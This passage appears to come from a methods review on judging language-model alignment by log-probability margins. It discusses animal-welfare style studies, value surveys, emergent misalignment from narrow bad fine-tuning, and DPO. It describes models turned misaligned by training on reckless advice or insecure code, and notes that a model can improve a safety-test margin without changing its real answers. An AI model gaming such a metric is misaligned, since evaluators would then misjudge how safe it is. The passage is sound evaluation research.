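*Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) uses margins to study how different styles of writing about animal welfare affect a model trained on them. Each of its 50 test items pairs a pro-welfare response with one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two responses share most of their animal-welfare vocabulary and differ in length by 1.26 tokens on average. The test suits the pretrained models in the study because it doesn't require them to follow instructions or generate text.

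Before fine-tuning, both models already favoured the pro-welfare response on 48 of 50 items, so Brazilek and Dunn relied mainly on the size of the margin. Training on hedged passages instead of assertive ones lowered the margin by 0.142 nats per token for Llama 3.2 1B and by 0.095 for Mistral 7B. These changes in probability are real, but the study was motivated by the advice people receive about subjects such as diet and pet care, and a small change in the margin between two prepared responses need not change that advice.

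When a value survey is scored by option probability, the result can also depend on which options are present. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the importance of family. Removing the unlikely option "not at all important" might lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise "not very important" from 7% to 15%. The ratio between these two answers would fall from 12 to 5, even though the question and model were the same.

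#### Reporting the two halves separately

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows how much a margin can hide. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as reckless medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each test prompt $q_i$, Nadaf takes one misaligned response $a_i^+$ and one aligned response $a_i^-$ of matched length, and defines

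$$M=M^+-M^-,\qquad M^{\pm}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log p_\theta(a_i^{\pm}\mid q_i)$$

where $B$ is the set of test prompts. A rise in $M$ can mean that misaligned responses became more probable or that aligned ones became less so. If both become more probable, $M$ can rise, fall or stay the same.

In one experiment, Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad data from four domains together. For comparison, a second model combined the weight changes from four separate training runs, one per domain. The changes in nats, relative to the original model, were:

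| | Misaligned half ($M^+$) | Aligned half ($M^-$) | Full margin ($M$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four domains together | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.3 |
| Four separate weight changes combined | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 |
| Difference | +12.6 | +21.8 | −9.2 |

Joint training had the larger effect when measured by the misaligned half, but the smaller effect when measured by the full margin. Nadaf chose the misaligned half as the main measure before the run and reports both results. The aligned half rose under all of these fine-tuning runs, for reasons Nadaf couldn't identify.

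In a control run, training on benign data from four domains raised the log-probability of the misaligned responses by 115.2 nats, about 90% of the rise from training on bad data. Yet a judge model classified only 1.0% of the control model's written answers as misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the model trained on bad data. Without the control and the written answers, a researcher could mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for a large increase in misalignment.

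The judged answers also had limitations. The judge scored alignment from 0 to 100, and reasonably coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. In one set of 2,100 answers, the judge used only ten different scores and gave more than four fifths of the answers either 20 or 30. A slight change in how the judge scores could therefore greatly change the misalignment rate. In another experiment, the judged rates did not show more misalignment after training on insecure code than after training on the same code presented as educational. Nadaf therefore uses log-probabilities for small effects and the judge to confirm large ones.

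These experiments used narrow fine-tuning rather than preference optimization, but the concern is at least as relevant to DPO, whose loss directly widens this kind of gap. If the training pairs resemble the pairs in a safety test, the model can improve its margin on the test by learning to separate prepared responses, while the answers it writes change much less or in a different way.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026)-separately measures how DPO affects the per-token margin between preferred and rejected responses and the distance between the model's sampled responses and human-written ones. When DPO followed supervised training on human responses, the samples moved further from human writing in all four settings. When DPO started from the unchanged model, they moved closer in three of the four. The margin can't reveal that difference because it is computed on prepared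 responses rather than text the model wrote.
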